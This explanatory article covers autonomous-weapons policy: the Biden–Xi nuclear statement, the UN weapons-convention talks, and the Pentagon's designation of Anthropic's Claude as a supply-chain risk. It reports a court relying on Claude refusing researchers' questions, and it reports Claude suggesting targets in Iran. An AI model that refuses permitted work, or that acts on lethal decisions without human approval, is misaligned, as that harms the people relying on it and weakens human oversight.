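In Lima in November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Their statement is political and not legally binding, and it came with no inspections. Inspectors would have trouble checking compliance because the evidence would be in the software and procedures of each country's most secret command system. The statement is still useful as a public standard, since a government that automated the decision would have to break its word openly or hide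 what it had done.

Both measures apply to the decision itself, so AI could still influence it. For example, early-warning software might report 40 incoming missiles with 99 percent confidence when the president has ten minutes to respond. The president would still decide, but nearly all the available information would come from the software. Senator Kirsten Gillibrand proposed a separate bill on June 2 that would also ban AI from nuclear targeting, but the committee did not include that ban.

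### The UN talks

Countries have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 treaty with 128 members. The treaty has separate protocols for weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. A new protocol needs consensus, so a single member can block it.

The leading proposal has two tiers, a ban on some autonomous weapons and restrictions on the rest. The International Committee of the Red Cross wants to prohibit weapons whose effects users can't predict and weapons that target people directly, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). It has long proposed that the remaining ones operate under limits on their targets, area and duration, only where no civilians are present, and with a person able to intervene. Roughly applied, this proposal and the American directive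 treat the same weapons differently:

| Weapon | American senior review | Red Cross proposal |
|---|---|---|
| Drone that steers into a truck its pilot selected | Exempt | Mostly unaffected |
| Supervised ship's gun that fires at missiles | Exempt | Allowed within limits |
| Drone that searches a road for military trucks | Required | Allowed within limits, if no civilians are present |
| Drone that searches for soldiers on foot | Required | Banned |

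The two systems differ most on the drone that hunts soldiers. Three officials could approve it under the American system, but nobody could under the Red Cross's. Even the Red Cross's distinction between people and equipment isn't perfectly clear, since an attack on a military truck will probably kill its driver.

The law of war already requires armies to distinguish soldiers from civilians, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions, whatever weapon they use. Opponents of a treaty can argue that this is enough. For example, a weapon that can't tell a bus from a tank is already illegal to use on a busy road. But existing law doesn't clearly forbid a drone that reliably finds and kills enemy soldiers, who are normally lawful targets, so a ban on such weapons would change the law. Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) reports another reason for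 a ban from the UN human rights office, which is that armed groups and criminals could increasingly get hold of weapons that target people. A ban wouldn't bind criminals, but fewer factories might then make weapons that they could steal or copy.

Before the November conference, a group of government experts agreed on elements for an instrument but not on whether it should be legally binding. Human Rights Watch's *Global Treaty Needed to Combat Autonomous Weapons Threat* (2026), a joint appeal with Amnesty International and Stop Killer Robots, called for a one-year mandate to negotiate a protocol. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama formally proposed negotiations on binding rules.

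About 100 countries supported binding rules, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed the plan, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*, which relays Reuters. The Red Cross's higher figure of 163 states refers to an October resolution in a UN General Assembly committee, which has more members and decides by majority vote. A government can also vote for a general call to negotiate without supporting a particular timetable.

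The conference ended in the early hours of November 21 with a compromise. Over the next two years, the experts will develop an instrument and recommend its legal status. Some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", and Yeni Safak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact* reports that participants replaced it with "develop". The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called the outcome a significant achievement and said a binding treaty was still possible, while the Red Cross called it a missed opportunity.

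The new wording lets the opponents take part without agreeing that the result should bind them. They could spend two years improving the text and then insist that it remain voluntary. But the conference has agreed for the first time to produce an instrument, and even a voluntary one would give governments a shared definition and a standard to criticise each other by.

Supporters could also negotiate elsewhere, as they did for the 1997 treaty on antipersonnel mines. They would then need no one's permission, but the countries with the most advanced weapons would probably stay out. A ban on autonomous targeting would also be harder to check than a mine ban. Inspectors can count mines in a warehouse, but a government could add a search mode to thousands of drones with a software update and remove it before an inspection.

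### The dispute over Anthropic's terms

An AI supplier can restrict uses of its model that the law allows. The Pentagon began using Anthropic's Claude in March 2025 under a usage policy written for government. By September, the Pentagon wanted to use it for "all lawful uses". Anthropic says it agreed to drop every restriction except those on mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

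In January 2026, Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts include "any lawful use" language. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) describes what followed, based on the appeals court's opinion. On February 24, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to accept the language. Anthropic refused on February 26, and on March 3 he formally declared Claude a "significant supply chain risk". On March 6, the department ordered its offices to remove Anthropic's products within 180 days.

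Anthropic's restriction on autonomous warfare did not keep Claude from being used in targeting. Two days after the refusal, Claude was reportedly suggesting targets in Iran through Maven, with people approving the strikes. Anthropic objected to weapons that would act without human approval, because it believes AI is not yet reliable enough to use in them safely.

The Pentagon argues partly that authority over how the military fights should rest with an elected government, which, unlike a company, is accountable for it. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon’s Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes Emil Michael, the Pentagon's technology chief, as saying that soldiers would sleep better knowing that no private company could insert its opinions into the chain of command. The Pentagon also argues that a model trained to refuse some tasks could fail during an operation.

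The argument about authority depends on the law and the Pentagon's own rules being adequate, but no law yet sets specific limits on autonomous weapons, the Pentagon can rewrite its directive alone, and the phrase "appropriate levels of human judgment" has no fixed meaning. Allowing "all lawful uses" therefore leaves most of the decision to the customer. The Pentagon also says that its AI doesn't select or strike targets by itself. If so, Anthropic's restriction would have changed little at present, and the dispute was mostly about future weapons and who gets to decide.

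Hegseth used two laws against the company, and the courts reached different results:

| | Procurement law for defence systems | Federal supply chain law of 2018 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, August 27 | For the Pentagon, 2–1, September 25 |
| Whose conduct can create a risk | An "adversary" | "Any person" |
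| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes | No, it followed from refusing a contract term |

The rulings apply laws that define risk differently, so they contradict each other less than they seem to. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the appeals court treated the San Francisco decision as different from its own case and did not reject it. But the courts do disagree about Hegseth's motive.

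According to Steptoe's *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026), the appeals court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and on Anthropic's statement that a possible military operation would violate its terms. The court had to decide only whether the Pentagon's worry was reasonable, giving the government the benefit of the doubt on national security. Refusing a researcher's question is also quite different from shutting down a defence system under attack, so the ruling is weak evidence that Claude would fail in combat.

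Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented because she thought Congress had written the law against threats such as foreign sabotage, not an American company that openly builds limits into its product. Under the ruling, she wrote, a contractor must accept the secretary's demands or risk being treated as a national security threat. If she is right, the designation will discourage other suppliers from setting limits. Anthropic says the designation has already cost it billions of dollars in business, according to Military Times' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026).

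Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case on October 13, and the government opposed the request on November 18 (Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the full court to agree to a rehearing, because it has reversed three major rulings that favoured the executive since 2018. For now, the Pentagon may exclude Claude from its systems and contracts. Contractors have to remove it only if a contracting officer tells them in writing to do so.

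### What other suppliers allow

Other large AI companies have loosened their public rules on military work. OpenAI removed a general ban on military uses in January 2024, and Google dropped its pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. OpenAI reached an agreement with the Pentagon as Anthropic's talks collapsed. OpenAI says the contract allows all lawful uses but bars its models from independently directing autonomous weapons where law or Pentagon policy requires human control. Since Directive 3000.09 permits autonomous weapons that pass its review, this limit may add little to the Pentagon's own rules. The full contracts aren't public, so outsiders can't compare them properly.

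A supplier can enforce a limit by objecting under the contract, but only if it learns what the customer is doing, which is difficult on a classified network. It can also cut off the customer's access, but NSPM-11 bars vendors from disabling AI systems that national security agencies rely on. The ban protects troops from losing a tool during a battle, but it also takes away the supplier's strongest response to a broken agreement.

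The remaining way for a supplier to limit use is to train the model to refuse. According to Mondaq, the appeals court majority treated this as a risk because Claude's training could constrain military operations even if Anthropic couldn't reach the model after delivery. A ban on remote shutdowns doesn't remove this limit, so the Pentagon's main protection is to test models before use or buy different ones.

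The main weakness of supplier limits as a safeguard is that customers can fairly easily buy different models. NSPM-11 tells agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI, and a customer can retrain an open-source model to remove its refusals. Most drones don't need a large language model. The terminal guidance modules in Ukraine run small vision models from specialised makers, which Anthropic's terms don't cover.
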